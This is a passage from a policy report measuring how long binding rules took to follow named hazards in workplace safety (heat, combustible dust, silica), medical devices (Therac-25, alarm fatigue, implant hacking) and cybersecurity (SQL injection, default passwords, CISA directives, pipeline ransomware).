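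Elsewhere OSHA relies on the general duty clause of its founding law. Its heat inspection programme gives priority to 55 high-risk industries, and by June 2026 the agency had extended it through 2031 (Occupational Health & Safety, *Federal Heat Safety Enforcement Program Extended Through 2031*, 2026). To cite an employer under the clause, an inspector must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. OSHA has lost heat cases because it could not prove all of this. In 2019 the commission that hears appeals against its citations threw out one over the death of a roofer in Ohio. With a heat rule, the inspector would only need to show that the employer had not provided the required water or breaks.

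### Combustible dust

Fine particles of sugar, wood, plastic or metal can explode when they hang in the air near a spark. The main warning came from the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents and makes recommendations but can't issue rules or fines. After investigating three dust explosions in two years, the board studied the problem as a whole. Its 2006 study identified 281 dust fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005, which killed 119 workers and injured 718 (figures from CSB's *Combustible Dust Investigations*). The board recommended that OSHA write a dust standard for general industry.

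On 7 February 2008, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia, killing 14 workers. That April the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring OSHA to issue a dust standard, but the Senate never voted on it. OSHA began a rulemaking in October 2009, about three years after the board's recommendation. By August 2016 it had not published a proposal and had several times postponed the small-business panel required first. It took the rule off its agenda in 2017. Twenty years after the recommendation, there is still no federal standard.

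Even a rulemaking that began the day the board published its 2006 study would almost certainly have been unfinished fifteen months later, when the Imperial Sugar explosion happened. The dates therefore don't support the critics who often cite that accident as a result of delay on this recommendation. Later events are stronger evidence about the effects of delay. The board investigated four more dust accidents after the study, and by 2016 it had made 45 recommendations about dust to various bodies, of which 17 were still open.

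OSHA has regulated dust in a single industry. NIOSH published safety recommendations for grain elevators and feed mills in September 1983, and OSHA adopted a rule on grain handling in December 1987, just over four years later. Part of the reason for the difference may be that grain handlers use similar equipment, while a general dust rule would have to cover sugar refineries, sawmills and metal shops, whose dusts ignite under different conditions.

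The other substitute is a set of private codes. The National Fire Protection Association, a standards organisation, publishes detailed codes on preventing dust explosions. They are voluntary unless a state or local government writes them into law, and the board found in 2006 that adoption and enforcement were patchy. They still have some legal weight, because OSHA can use them as proof that an industry recognises the hazard. After the Imperial Sugar explosion, OSHA proposed more than $8 million in penalties for violations at two of the company's plants, under the general duty clause and existing rules such as those on housekeeping and electrical equipment. It could do so only after the explosion had drawn inspectors to the plants, which is often how the general duty clause works.

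### Silica

Workers breathe crystalline silica when they cut, drill or blast stone, sand or concrete. It causes lung cancer and silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. Warnings about silica are much older than OSHA. Hundreds of men died after drilling a tunnel through silica rock at Hawks Nest, West Virginia, in 1930 and 1931. The Labor Department held a national conference on silicosis in 1936 and released a film, *Stop Silicosis*, in 1938.

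OSHA had a limit for silica from 1971. In November 1974, NIOSH recommended a stricter one and estimated that 1.2 million workers were exposed. OSHA responded unusually fast, with an advance notice of rulemaking on 27 December 1974. *Status of Silica Standards* (1977), a February memo, gave 1 July 1977 as the best estimate of when the proposed rule would come out.

OSHA published the proposal in September 2013. A year earlier, Claims Journal (2012), an insurance trade publication, reported on a Senate hearing at which Tom Harkin, the committee's Democratic chairman, called OSHA's slowness "simply unconscionable". OSHA published the final rule on 25 March 2016. Construction firms had to comply from September 2017 and most other employers from June 2018. A federal appeals court rejected the industry's challenges in December 2017.

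The lag depends on the starting point. It was two and a half years from the proposal, about 19 years from 1997, when OSHA says its work began, 41 years from the criteria document and 80 years from the Labor Department's conference.

The 2016 rule allows an average of 50 micrograms of silica per cubic metre of air over a working day, the same concentration that NIOSH recommended in 1974. The old limit had allowed about twice as much in factories and about five times as much in construction. Four decades of further work gave OSHA a case that the courts accepted, including stronger evidence on lung cancer and more proof that employers could meet the limit with water sprays and vacuum attachments.

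### Was the delay justified?

Some of the delay may have been justified. A criteria document was a recommendation from a research body, and NIOSH had doubts about the early ones. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Anthony Robbins, NIOSH's third director, cut back on them partly because many were "mostly toxicological reviews" with too little evidence from exposed workers. OSHA could not just copy such a document into law, as its loss of the 1989 air contaminants rule later confirmed.

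OSHA also had to choose which hazards to regulate first. GAO found in 1977 that neither agency had adequate data to set priorities, and that the two often gave the same substance different priorities. OSHA delayed action on several documents because it considered them unimportant. Because it could issue only a few major health rules a year, it was reasonable to leave isopropyl alcohol for later. Suspected carcinogens were more likely to get rules, which suggests that OSHA did rank hazards, at least roughly.

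Employers instead objected that the 2024 heat proposal was too prescriptive and ignored differences between workplaces, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Federal Heat Safety Rule Still Moving Forward* (2026). Some of the difficulty is technical, because employers can measure heat with either the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, or wet bulb globe temperature, which also reflects sun and wind, and the two can trigger protection at different times. Neither problem explains why 49 years passed before OSHA first asked the public about a heat rule.

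The critics' best evidence is how little OSHA did about hazards that nobody considered minor. GAO calculated that at the pace of the early 1970s, OSHA would take more than a century to set the standards already needed, while industry introduced about 500 new chemicals a year. The Office of Technology Assessment found that health rules up to 1984 took a little over two years on average from first announcement to final publication, so most of the delay came before OSHA had announced anything. Industry's warnings about cost were not always reliable. Plastics makers met the vinyl chloride limit soon after telling a court it was impossible.

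NIOSH's parent department objected to GAO's gloomy picture, saying that a count of standards could not show whether conditions were improving because both agencies had other programmes that helped workers. The documents may have helped workers even without a rule, because NIOSH sent them to companies, unions and professional bodies, and an employer could act on one years before OSHA did. But GAO noted that NIOSH had never measured how much its programmes had improved working conditions, so nobody knows how many of the 37 hazards without an OSHA rule became less dangerous.

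## Medical devices: from hazard reports to law and hospital accreditation

Action on an American workplace hazard usually has to come from OSHA, but several authorities can act on a dangerous medical device. Congress can pass a law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates devices, can keep a new device off the market or press the manufacturer to recall an existing one. The Joint Commission, a private accreditor, can set conditions for how hospitals use and maintain their equipment. The FDA's powers are mostly over manufacturers, and the Joint Commission has no power over them, so hospitals can face a new duty about a hazard while the device that causes it stays the same.

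### How device hazards get named

Most named device hazards start as incident reports. Makers, hospitals and clinicians report deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE. One report rarely shows whether the device or the user was at fault, but thousands of reports are hard to dismiss. In 2019 the FDA published an analysis of 109,997 incidents with surgical staplers since 2011, including 412 deaths. ECRI, which had investigated 75 stapler accidents over two decades and issued 42 safety alerts, then put stapler misuse first on its hazard list for 2020.

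In 2021 the FDA placed staplers used inside the body under stricter controls. It had proposed the change in April 2019, months before ECRI's list came out, so comparing only the dates of the list and the final controls could give the list undue credit.

ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026 Executive Brief* dates the yearly list to 2008. The second edition appeared that December, according to HealthLeaders Media's *Top hazards from medical devices in hospitals* (2008). To compile the list, ECRI's experts search problem-report databases, their own laboratory's test results and the published literature, and ask hospital contacts what worries them, as *Alarms #1 tech risk despite focus, according to ECRI* describes.

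ECRI's hazard lists reflect a judgment about priorities. *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2011* (2010) says that it does not rank hazards by reporting frequency or severity. *Top 10 Technology Hazards* (2017) acknowledges that any such list is "arbitrary to a degree".

Hazards can also leave the list without becoming safer. CBS News' *Health Technology* reported that ECRI dropped five of the first edition's hazards from the second because it considered others more urgent. One of the five, errors in radiation therapy, returned at the top of the 2011 list.

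### The Dalkon Shield and the 1976 device law

Congress first gave the FDA authority over devices in 1938, but only over devices already on sale. To remove one, the agency had to prove in court that it was dangerous or mislabelled. *Medical Device Amendments of 1975* (1975), a Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare report on the bill that became the device law, describes how slow this was. The FDA spent five years and about half a million dollars to remove the Relaxicisor, a slimming aid that sent electric shocks through the muscles. The agency first seized the Diapulse, a heat-generating machine, in December 1965 but did not win an injunction against its maker until 1972.

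Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon all recognised the need for a stronger law. In 1970 a government panel led by Theodore Cooper, the director of the National Heart and Lung Institute, reported that a search of the medical literature had found about 10,000 injuries from devices, 731 of them fatal. Heart valves accounted for 512 of the deaths. Intrauterine devices (IUDs), contraceptives placed in the womb, accounted for only 10 deaths but about 8,000 injuries. The panel recommended approval before sale for some devices, standards for others, and an exemption for the rest.

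The Dalkon Shield, an IUD, went on sale in the United States in 1971. About two million American women used it before its dangers, which included severe pelvic infections, became widely known. Its maker stopped selling it there in June 1974. At a Senate hearing on 28 January 1975, every witness, including the head of the FDA, said that a device law could have prevented many of the deaths and much of the illness. President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on 28 May 1976, sixteen months after the hearing.

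The Senate committee's dates suggest that concern about the Dalkon Shield did less to spur interest in legislation than the FDA says, looking back after fifty years. The Senate had passed a device bill on 1 February 1974, while the Shield was still on sale, but the House did not finish its work on it. In March 1975 the committee sent an identical bill back to the Senate. The 1975 hearing on the Shield therefore came too late to shape the Senate's bill, though it may well have helped the second attempt succeed.

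Concern about IUDs in general predated the 1975 hearing. A House subcommittee had held five days of hearings on them by the time the Senate committee took evidence in 1973. An army doctor told the senators that the existing law allowed him to make an IUD out of a paperclip. So the Shield was probably part of the argument from early on, alongside heart valves, pacemakers and quack machines. The lag from the 1970 panel report was about six years.

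### The Therac-25 overdoses

The 1976 law let a maker avoid a full review by showing that its new device was equivalent to one already on the market. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) did this for the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Earlier machines had physical interlocks that stopped the beam if the equipment was in the wrong position. In the Therac-25, AECL left most of those checks to software.

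The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by AECL, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987 (Leveson, *Medical Devices*). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the FDA declared the machine defective under US law on 10 February 1987, after the second accident at a clinic in Yakima, Washington. The FDA asked AECL to recommend that customers stop routine treatment, and AECL wrote to them on 20 February, about 20 months after the first overdose.

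The FDA had concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe, so it asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable, the part that moves the right equipment into the beam's path. In late May it approved AECL's correction plan with conditions and rated the recall Class I, its most serious category. AECL issued the final plan on 21 July, and the recommendation to stop routine treatment stayed in effect until August.

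These steps dealt with one machine. Other makers could still rely on software for safety, and an FDA official named Miller wrote in 1987 that he would not be surprised by further software errors "with this or other equipment". More general requirements took longer:

- The Safe Medical Devices Act, which became law in November 1990, required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries from devices. It also let the FDA regulate how makers design their products.
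- The FDA used that second power in a rule of October 1996, which covers devices that run on software.
- The international standard IEC 62304 followed in 2006. It sets out how makers should develop and maintain device software, with stricter steps where a failure could do more harm. It is voluntary in itself, although regulators accept compliance with it as evidence that a maker has worked carefully.

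The 1990 law required hospitals to report accidents like these, which they previously had no federal duty to do. But Congress had other reasons to act. GAO had told Congress that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals, and a congressional committee had investigated the Björk-Shiley heart valve, which could fracture inside patients. The accidents may have added to the pressure, but there is little evidence that the law would have failed without them.

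The case that the Therac-25 led to IEC 62304 is weaker still. The standard appeared in 2006, nineteen years after the last overdose, and by then many devices depended on software. Engineers have long taught the Therac-25 as a cautionary tale, so it probably influenced the people who write such standards, but nobody can measure that influence from the dates. Leveson mentions that there was no official investigation, which makes the influence harder to trace. An inquiry would have produced formal recommendations, and later lawmakers or committees might have recorded their responses.

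Similar errors continued. ECRI found over 40 reports of software errors, required software changes or dose miscalculations in radiotherapy systems between July 2009 and July 2010.

### Alarms that nobody hears

Heart monitors, ventilators and other hospital devices sound an alarm when they detect trouble. On some units they produce several hundred alarms per patient per day, many of which need no response. Staff stop noticing the alarms, or turn them down or off, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

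The Joint Commission had a binding requirement on alarms before ECRI's list existed. In 2003 and 2004, one of its earliest National Patient Safety Goals, which accredited hospitals must meet, covered the testing, settings and volume of alarms. The commission retired the goal in 2005 because it felt the problem had received enough attention, according to its *Alarm system safety* (2013).

Alarms were on ECRI's first list in 2008 and topped the second. In February 2010 the *Boston Globe* reported on a patient who had died after someone turned off a critical alarm. The FDA, ECRI, the Joint Commission and two engineering bodies held a summit on alarms in October 2011. In a March 2012 survey, 90% of hospital respondents agreed that managing alarms was a safety issue, but fewer than half of respondents had an organisation-wide process for it.

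The commission then moved quickly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January–February 2013 | Consultation on a proposed goal, with 2,700 respondents |
| 8 April 2013 | Alert to hospitals |
| 25 June 2013 | Publication of the goal |
| 1 July 2014 | Hospital leaders must have made alarm safety a priority |
| End of 2014 | Hospitals must have identified their most important alarms |
| 1 January 2016 | Hospitals must have policies on changing or disabling alarms, and must train staff |

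The Joint Commission's alert, *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), was guidance, in which the commission told hospitals that they "should consider" its suggestions or reasonable alternatives. The commission's goal, which ECRI's *Alarm Management as a Patient Safety Goal* (2013) dates to June 2013, was a condition of accreditation. The goal came eleven weeks after the alert, but the alert did not prompt it, because the commission had already finished consulting on it. The goal came about five years after ECRI's first list.

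Of the four cases, this one has the best evidence that a warning helped to produce a requirement. The commission cited ECRI's ranking in its published reasons, and George Mills, a director at the commission, told the trade magazine 24x7 that "clinical alarms is always on the list". But the commission also cited press coverage, 80 deaths in its own database from January 2009 to June 2012, and 566 alarm-related deaths in an FDA database from January 2005 to June 2010. Those deaths were a reason both for ECRI to list the hazard and for the commission to act on it. ECRI may have affected the requirement's timing and content, partly because it helped to run the summit, but the commission might have acted anyway.

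The Joint Commission's alarm goal took about 20 months from the summit, while OSHA's significant standards took 93 months on average from the first public notice. The commission does not have to go through federal rulemaking or show that every industry can afford a requirement. Other private bodies can also act quickly, as doctors and insurers did on anaesthesia monitoring. Private requirements are also easy to withdraw, and the commission had earlier dropped its first alarm goal after two years without asking a legislature or court.

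The alarm requirement was also less demanding than an OSHA exposure limit. Each hospital chooses which alarms matter most and writes its own policies for them. Manufacturers had no new duty to build quieter or more accurate monitors. The requirement remains, in similar wording, in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026.

### Hackable implants

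In May 2008 a team of university researchers and a cardiologist presented a study of an implantable defibrillator, which also works as a pacemaker and can shock the heart back into a normal rhythm. Using radio equipment in a laboratory, they read patient data from the device, changed its settings and made it deliver a shock. They did not try this on a patient.

The FDA responded with guidance. In October 2014 it advised makers on what security information to include in applications to sell a device, and in December 2016 it advised them on handling security weaknesses in devices already in use. Makers had good reason to follow the 2014 guidance because they needed the FDA's permission to sell, and Parrillo found that firms in this position often treat optional advice as compulsory. In August 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers, which needed a software update to fix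 a security flaw.

Congress made the duties binding in December 2022, in a section of a large spending law. The section took effect on 29 March 2023 and most likely covers any device with software that connects to the internet (Won and Shapiro, 2023, *It's the Law Now*). Makers must have a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses, be able to supply updates, and list the software components in the product. Until 1 October 2023, the FDA would generally not refuse to accept an application only because this information was missing (FDA, 2023).

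The law came about fourteen and a half years after the 2008 study. The study is a good marker of when the hazard was named, but it is doubtful that it caused a law passed so much later. By 2022, criminals had spent years attacking hospital computer networks for ransom, which gave Congress a reason to act unrelated to pacemakers.

The duties apply when a maker submits a device for FDA review, according to the agency's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. Older devices can stay in use without meeting them. ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* still lists older devices that no longer receive adequate security updates as a threat, and advises hospitals to protect those they can't replace.

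Alarms and hackable implants both became prominent hazards in 2008. The Joint Commission set binding alarm requirements for hospitals in 2013, and Congress set binding cybersecurity requirements for device makers in 2022. Part of the nine-year gap reflects the different routes, because a private accreditor can act without Congress. The evidence of harm also differed, since regulators could cite hundreds of alarm-related deaths, while the hacking study demonstrated a danger that had not yet hurt a patient. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

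### One list, item by item

The four cases are famous partly because a law or standard followed them. ECRI's November 2010 list of ten hazards is a fairer sample for judging how often that happens. The table gives the most relevant national standard for each hazard on the list.

| Hazard on the list for 2011 | Binding standard | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dose errors in radiation therapy | No specific national standard; state rules vary | – |
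| 2. Alarm hazards | Joint Commission goal | Adopted June 2013 |
| 3. Contaminated endoscopes | Law requiring makers of certain reusable devices to prove that their cleaning instructions work | Adopted December 2016 |
| 4. High radiation dose from CT scans | Joint Commission imaging requirements | In force July 2015 |
| 5. Data loss and other health IT failures | None for the hazard as a whole | – |
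| 6. Tubing misconnections | None nationally; California restricts connectors in its hospitals | California's in force from 2016 |
| 7. Oversedation from patient-controlled painkiller pumps | Joint Commission requirement to monitor high-risk opioid patients | In force January 2018 |
| 8. Needlesticks | OSHA rule | Adopted January 2001, before the list |
| 9. Surgical fires | Medicare rule adopting a fire code with operating-room precautions | Adopted May 2016 |
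| 10. Defibrillator failures | FDA order requiring stricter approval of automated external defibrillators | Adopted early 2015 |

Needlesticks already had a binding rule when ECRI published the list. Within about seven years, six of the other nine hazards gained a national standard that dealt with at least part of the problem.

The Joint Commission's requirements match ECRI's warnings reasonably closely for alarms, CT scans and opioids. For CT, ECRI had noted that diagnostic radiology had no regulatory dose limit. The commission did not create one, but it now requires a physicist to check each scanner every year and confirm that the measured dose is within 20% of the displayed dose. Hospitals must also review scans whose dose exceeds the expected range. For opioids, ECRI cited a 2007 study that monitored surgical patients continuously and found dangerously slow breathing in 41% of them, compared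 with 1% to 2% in earlier publications. The commission now requires monitoring only for patients the hospital identifies as high risk, which is narrower than ECRI's advice on pumps.

The other three standards match their hazards less closely. ECRI blamed contaminated endoscopes mainly on staff who skipped cleaning steps and on damaged equipment, while the 2016 law deals with manufacturers' instructions. ECRI blamed many defibrillator failures on flat batteries, which a stricter approval process can only partly prevent. Its main advice on surgical fires was to stop giving patients pure oxygen through an open mask during surgery on the head, neck or upper chest, with limited exceptions, while the Medicare rule covers fire precautions more broadly. Between three and six of the nine hazards therefore got a binding standard, depending on how strictly one counts.

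By the looser count, this is much faster than OSHA's response to NIOSH's warnings, which led to rules on nine of 53 hazards within ten years. Several authorities can act on a device hazard, and a requirement to have a policy is easier to write than an exposure limit. Counting from ECRI's list also understates the delay, because some of the hazards were already known. The Joint Commission had issued an alert on surgical fires in 2003, seven years before the list, and safety experts had recommended closer monitoring of patients on painkiller pumps since at least 2007. The list has only ten hazards, so a different edition could easily give a different proportion.

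Accreditation was not clearly faster than federal action in these six cases. The Joint Commission's requirements on alarms, CT and opioids came about three, five and seven years after the hazard reports, while the three requirements from Congress and federal agencies took about four, five and a half, and six years. The accreditor could more easily address hazards that came from how hospitals used their machines, such as badly chosen CT settings or unwatched patients.

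The list probably didn't cause most of these standards either. Congress passed the cleaning-instructions law after doctors traced outbreaks of drug-resistant bacteria to a type of endoscope in 2014 and 2015. Those outbreaks are a more obvious trigger than a list entry from 2010.

Accreditation requirements are harder to date than federal rules because the Joint Commission's current goals carry no adoption dates for individual requirements. The 2026 edition replaced the old safety goals without adding new requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025), so matching ECRI's list against that edition alone would date every requirement years too late. The edition requires hospitals to keep resuscitation equipment available and to meet professional safety standards in therapeutic radiology. Both requirements relate to hazards on the list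 but are too general to count as aimed at defibrillator failures or dose errors.

Some hazards persist after standards address them. In 2010 ECRI wrote that efforts to design connectors that could not join the wrong tubes had made "little if any progress". Safer connectors now exist, and many countries use them widely, but few American hospitals have adopted them. ECRI therefore ranked misconnections fifth on its 2026 list of hazards, where the misuse of AI chatbots ranked first. Poor cleaning instructions ranked seventh, nine years after Congress legislated on them.

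## Cybersecurity: from published weaknesses to contracts and law

Most of the best-known cybersecurity rules came six to twenty years after the first published warning. The field looks much faster than workplace safety because even more authorities can act on computer security than on medical devices, and a few of them can impose a requirement within weeks of an attack.

### Who names weaknesses and who can bind

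Independent researchers name many weaknesses, often in online magazines, mailing lists or conference talks. Some weaknesses are types of mistake that programmers keep making, such as those ranked in OWASP's Top 10. Others are single flaws in one product, which get an identifier called a CVE number. The US government's main database lists more than 160,000 of these flaws. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal civilian networks and critical infrastructure, keeps a far shorter catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used.

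Card companies such as Visa can bind shops through their contracts with banks, and cyber insurers set conditions for their customers. Sector regulators can bind an industry. For example, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates pipeline security, and the power grid has its own mandatory standards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue orders to most civilian federal agencies but generally not to private firms. Legislatures can bind nearly everyone. Congress, for example, set security duties for makers of medical devices.

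These powers leave gaps. Regulators in some sectors require little or nothing, and water is the clearest example, according to *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?*, an article by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that works with utilities.

### SQL injection and the card companies

Many websites keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. If a site copies whatever a visitor types into a login form straight into one of those commands, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database reveal or change its contents, including other customers' card numbers. This attack is called SQL injection, and programmers can prevent it by making the site treat typed text only as data.

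The Pwnie Awards, tongue-in-cheek annual prizes from security researchers, credit a hacker called Rain Forest Puppy with the discovery. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) described it in the online magazine *Phrack* and reported that Microsoft did not see a problem. Thirteen months later, *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000) explained the technique at length on a public mailing list, using a security website's discussion forum as the example.

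| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 December 1998 | First published description |
| June 2001 | Visa's own security programme takes effect |
| 13 January 2003 | First OWASP Top 10 |
| 15 December 2004 | Card industry standard names SQL injection |
| June 2005 | Deadline for most merchants to comply |
| September 2006 | Revised standard adds code reviews or firewalls for web applications |
| 30 June 2008 | That addition becomes compulsory |

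*Open Source Group Issues Top Ten Web Vulnerabilities* (Webster, 2003) reported that OWASP's volunteers called the flaws on their first list "surprisingly common". Nobody had to act on the list until the card companies adopted it. Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2004) requires businesses that store, process or transmit card data to write web software according to guidelines such as OWASP's. It cites the Top 10 by title and lists ten kinds of mistake that match OWASP's 2004 edition almost word for word. This is much better evidence that a list shaped a requirement than any of ECRI's hazard lists offers.

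The lag was six years from the *Phrack* article and 23 months from OWASP's first list. It may have been shorter for some merchants. Huynh (2006), a Visa security specialist, says in the presentation *Security in the Payment Card Industry* that Visa had required banks since June 2001 to make sure their merchants followed an earlier programme, on which the card companies modelled PCI DSS. If that programme already covered SQL injection, the duty came before OWASP's list.

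Enforcing the standard was harder than writing it. In July 2005 MasterCard required firms scanning merchants' websites to check for everything on OWASP's list. Eight months later it cut the compulsory tests to two, SQL injection and a related attack called cross-site scripting. SC Media's *Shedding some light on PCI DSS* interprets the change as an admission that many approved scanning firms could not run the full set of tests. Assessors also certified companies that attackers then robbed. Heartland Payment Systems passed its assessment in 2008, before discovering that criminals had used SQL injection to enter its network and steal data on about 130 million cards.

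The card companies have kept tightening the terms. Since 31 March 2025, businesses have had to protect their public web applications with an automated tool. Previously, they could review the applications for flaws instead. The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains PCI DSS, announced the change three years in advance. It can also make small corrections without any public procedure. In July 2009 it issued a new version that restored a sentence it had deleted by mistake, according to the history in its *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025).

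Public law has done less about SQL injection itself. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, settled a case against the clothing company Guess in June 2003 over a site that was open to the attack. The agency relied on its general power over deceptive claims, much as OSHA relies on employers' general duty when it has no specific rule. In 2009 Nevada passed a law requiring businesses that accept cards to follow PCI DSS, more than four years after contracts first required it. Nearly 28 years after SQL injection was first described, no federal statute or rule aimed at it binds American website operators in general. OWASP still ranked injection flaws third on its list in 2021.

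### Factory-set passwords

Manufacturers have often shipped routers, cameras and other equipment with the same username and password on every unit, and many owners never change them. Visa's 2004 standard told businesses to change these defaults before connecting a system to their network, because the factory settings were "well known in hacker communities". The rule applied only to businesses that handled card data, so manufacturers could go on selling equipment with shared passwords. Two years later Huynh still listed default accounts among the five main weaknesses in payment software. In June 2013 the US government's computer emergency team published an alert about default passwords on internet-connected systems, but it was only guidance.

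In September 2016 attackers used malicious software called Mirai to take over cameras, video recorders and home routers. Mirai searched the internet for devices and tried about sixty common username and password pairs on each. The attackers then flooded their targets with traffic from these devices. They knocked the journalist Brian Krebs's website offline that month, and on 21 October an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, cut many Americans off from services such as Twitter and Netflix.

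California adopted the first law on 28 September 2018. It took effect on 1 January 2020 and requires makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features. A device that people can log in to from outside their home network meets the standard if each unit has its own password, or if users must set a new one before first use. Only government lawyers can enforce the law.

Britain followed the expected order more closely. In October 2018 the government published a voluntary code for makers of connected consumer products, and its first point was to stop using default passwords. Parliament passed an enabling law in December 2022. Ministers made the regulations that contain the ban in September 2023, nearly five years after the code, and the duties began on 29 April 2024. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

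The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted on 23 October 2024, is much broader, covering most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It requires products to be secure in their default configuration and protected against unauthorised access, but does not ban default passwords by name. The law set September 2026 as the start date for reporting exploited flaws and 11 December 2027 for its main duties. The European Commission had adopted narrower security rules for wireless devices in October 2021, to apply from August 2024, but postponed them by a year because the technical standards that manufacturers needed were not ready.

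Congress took a smaller step in 2020 with a law on the connected devices that federal agencies buy and use. In December 2023 OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to inventory their devices by September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that by September 2026 only seven of the 22 agencies it reviewed had fully met the inventory requirements. OMB had not issued updated guidance for the 2026 fiscal year. In July 2026, attackers disrupted water services by changing the passwords on industrial controllers.

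### A catalogue that creates the duty

On 3 November 2021 CISA published its catalogue of exploited flaws and, in *BOD 22-01*, ordered federal civilian agencies to fix everything in it. Agencies had two weeks to fix flaws with a CVE number from 2021 or later and six months for older ones. The order also covered future entries, which CISA adds within 24 hours of learning that attackers have used a flaw, provided that a clear fix exists. The lag between CISA listing a flaw and agencies becoming legally responsible for fixing it was therefore zero.

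Many of the flaws were already old. The security blogger jericho (2021) counted 292 entries in the first catalogue, 100 of them due to be fixed within two weeks. About 200 dated from 2017 to 2020, according to Security Magazine, so some had been public for roughly four years. Attackers usually acted much sooner. A study cited by CISA found that they had exploited under 4% of flaws, half of those within two days of disclosure and three quarters within 28 days.

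An order without a penalty also falls short of a binding standard. CISA required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reviewed a later order of the same type, on cloud security. Ampyx Cyber reports that 88 of the 102 agencies covered had missed the June 2025 deadline, and 78 were still behind in February 2026. The inspector general concluded that such orders have "no enforcement mechanism", although CISA can report an agency's failures to OMB. The FDA's optional guidance probably puts more pressure on manufacturers that need its permission to sell a device than these orders put on agencies.

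CISA replaced the 2021 order on 10 June 2026. CISA (2026) now ranks the urgency of a fix by four factors: whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much control they would gain. The shortest deadline is three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*, while agencies may put off fixing less risky flaws. CyberScoop reported that CISA made the change partly because artificial intelligence is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks.

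CISA only encourages private companies to follow these deadlines, but cloud providers that sell to federal agencies will have to. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires them to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. Providers that want to keep their federal customers have a stronger reason to comply than the agencies do.

### Colonial Pipeline

On 8 May 2021 the Colonial Pipeline Company, which supplies fuel to much of the American East Coast, announced that it had halted operations because of ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. TSA issued a binding directive 18 days later, and it took effect on 28 May. It required pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator who could be reached at any time, and check their own practices for gaps. A second directive, issued on 19 July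 and in effect a week later, required specific protections, a recovery plan and a yearly outside review.

TSA could move this fast because a 2001 law lets it issue a security directive without notice or public comment when it decides that transport needs immediate protection (DHS, *Ratification of Security Directive*, 2021). A directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it, and the board did so in both cases.

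Warnings came well before the attack. In April 2012 a Homeland Security newsletter reported that intruders were targeting the computer networks of natural gas pipeline companies. In February 2020 CISA published an alert about ransomware that had forced a gas facility to shut down for about two days. The lag was nine years from the newsletter and 15 months from the ransomware alert. TSA had the emergency power throughout, but its guidelines for pipeline companies were voluntary. GAO reported in 2018 that TSA's pipeline security staff had at one point fallen to one person.

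TSA has renewed the emergency measures every year. In 2022 it rewrote the second directive to give companies more choice about how to meet its goals, according to DHS. It proposed a permanent rule in November 2024, three and a half years after the attack. By September 2025 the second directive was in its sixth revision, and TSA then sought approval for another three years of the related paperwork. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* reports the agency's estimate that this will take 100 operators about 80,000 hours a year, or 800 hours each.

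### Is cybersecurity faster than workplace safety?

The table shows how many years passed from each of three starting points to adoption. For passwords, the first warning is Visa's 2004 standard and the listing is the 2013 government alert. For pipelines, the first warning is the 2012 newsletter and the listing is the 2020 alert.

| Standard | Adopted | In effect | Years from first warning | Years from listing or alert | Time from attack |
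|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card contract, SQL injection | Dec 2004 | June 2005 | 6.0 | 1.9 | – |
| California, default passwords | Sept 2018 | Jan 2020 | 13.8 | 5.3 | 2.0 years |
| UK, default passwords | Sept 2023 | April 2024 | 18.7 | 10.2 | 7.0 years |
| EU, product security | Oct 2024 | Dec 2027 | 19.9 | 11.3 | 8.1 years |
| US order on exploited flaws | Nov 2021 | Nov 2021 to May 2022 | up to about 4 | 0 | – |
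| US pipeline directive | May 2021 | May 2021 | 9.1 | 1.3 | 18 days |

The six cybersecurity cases had a median lag of 3.6 years from listing to rule, less than half the median of between eight and nine years for the sixteen OSHA rules that followed early NIOSH documents. Those documents are closer to listings than to first warnings. Measured from the first warning, several of the cybersecurity cases took longer than most of the OSHA rules. The comparison is rough because three of the six cases concern essentially the same hazard, and all six are famous partly because a rule followed.

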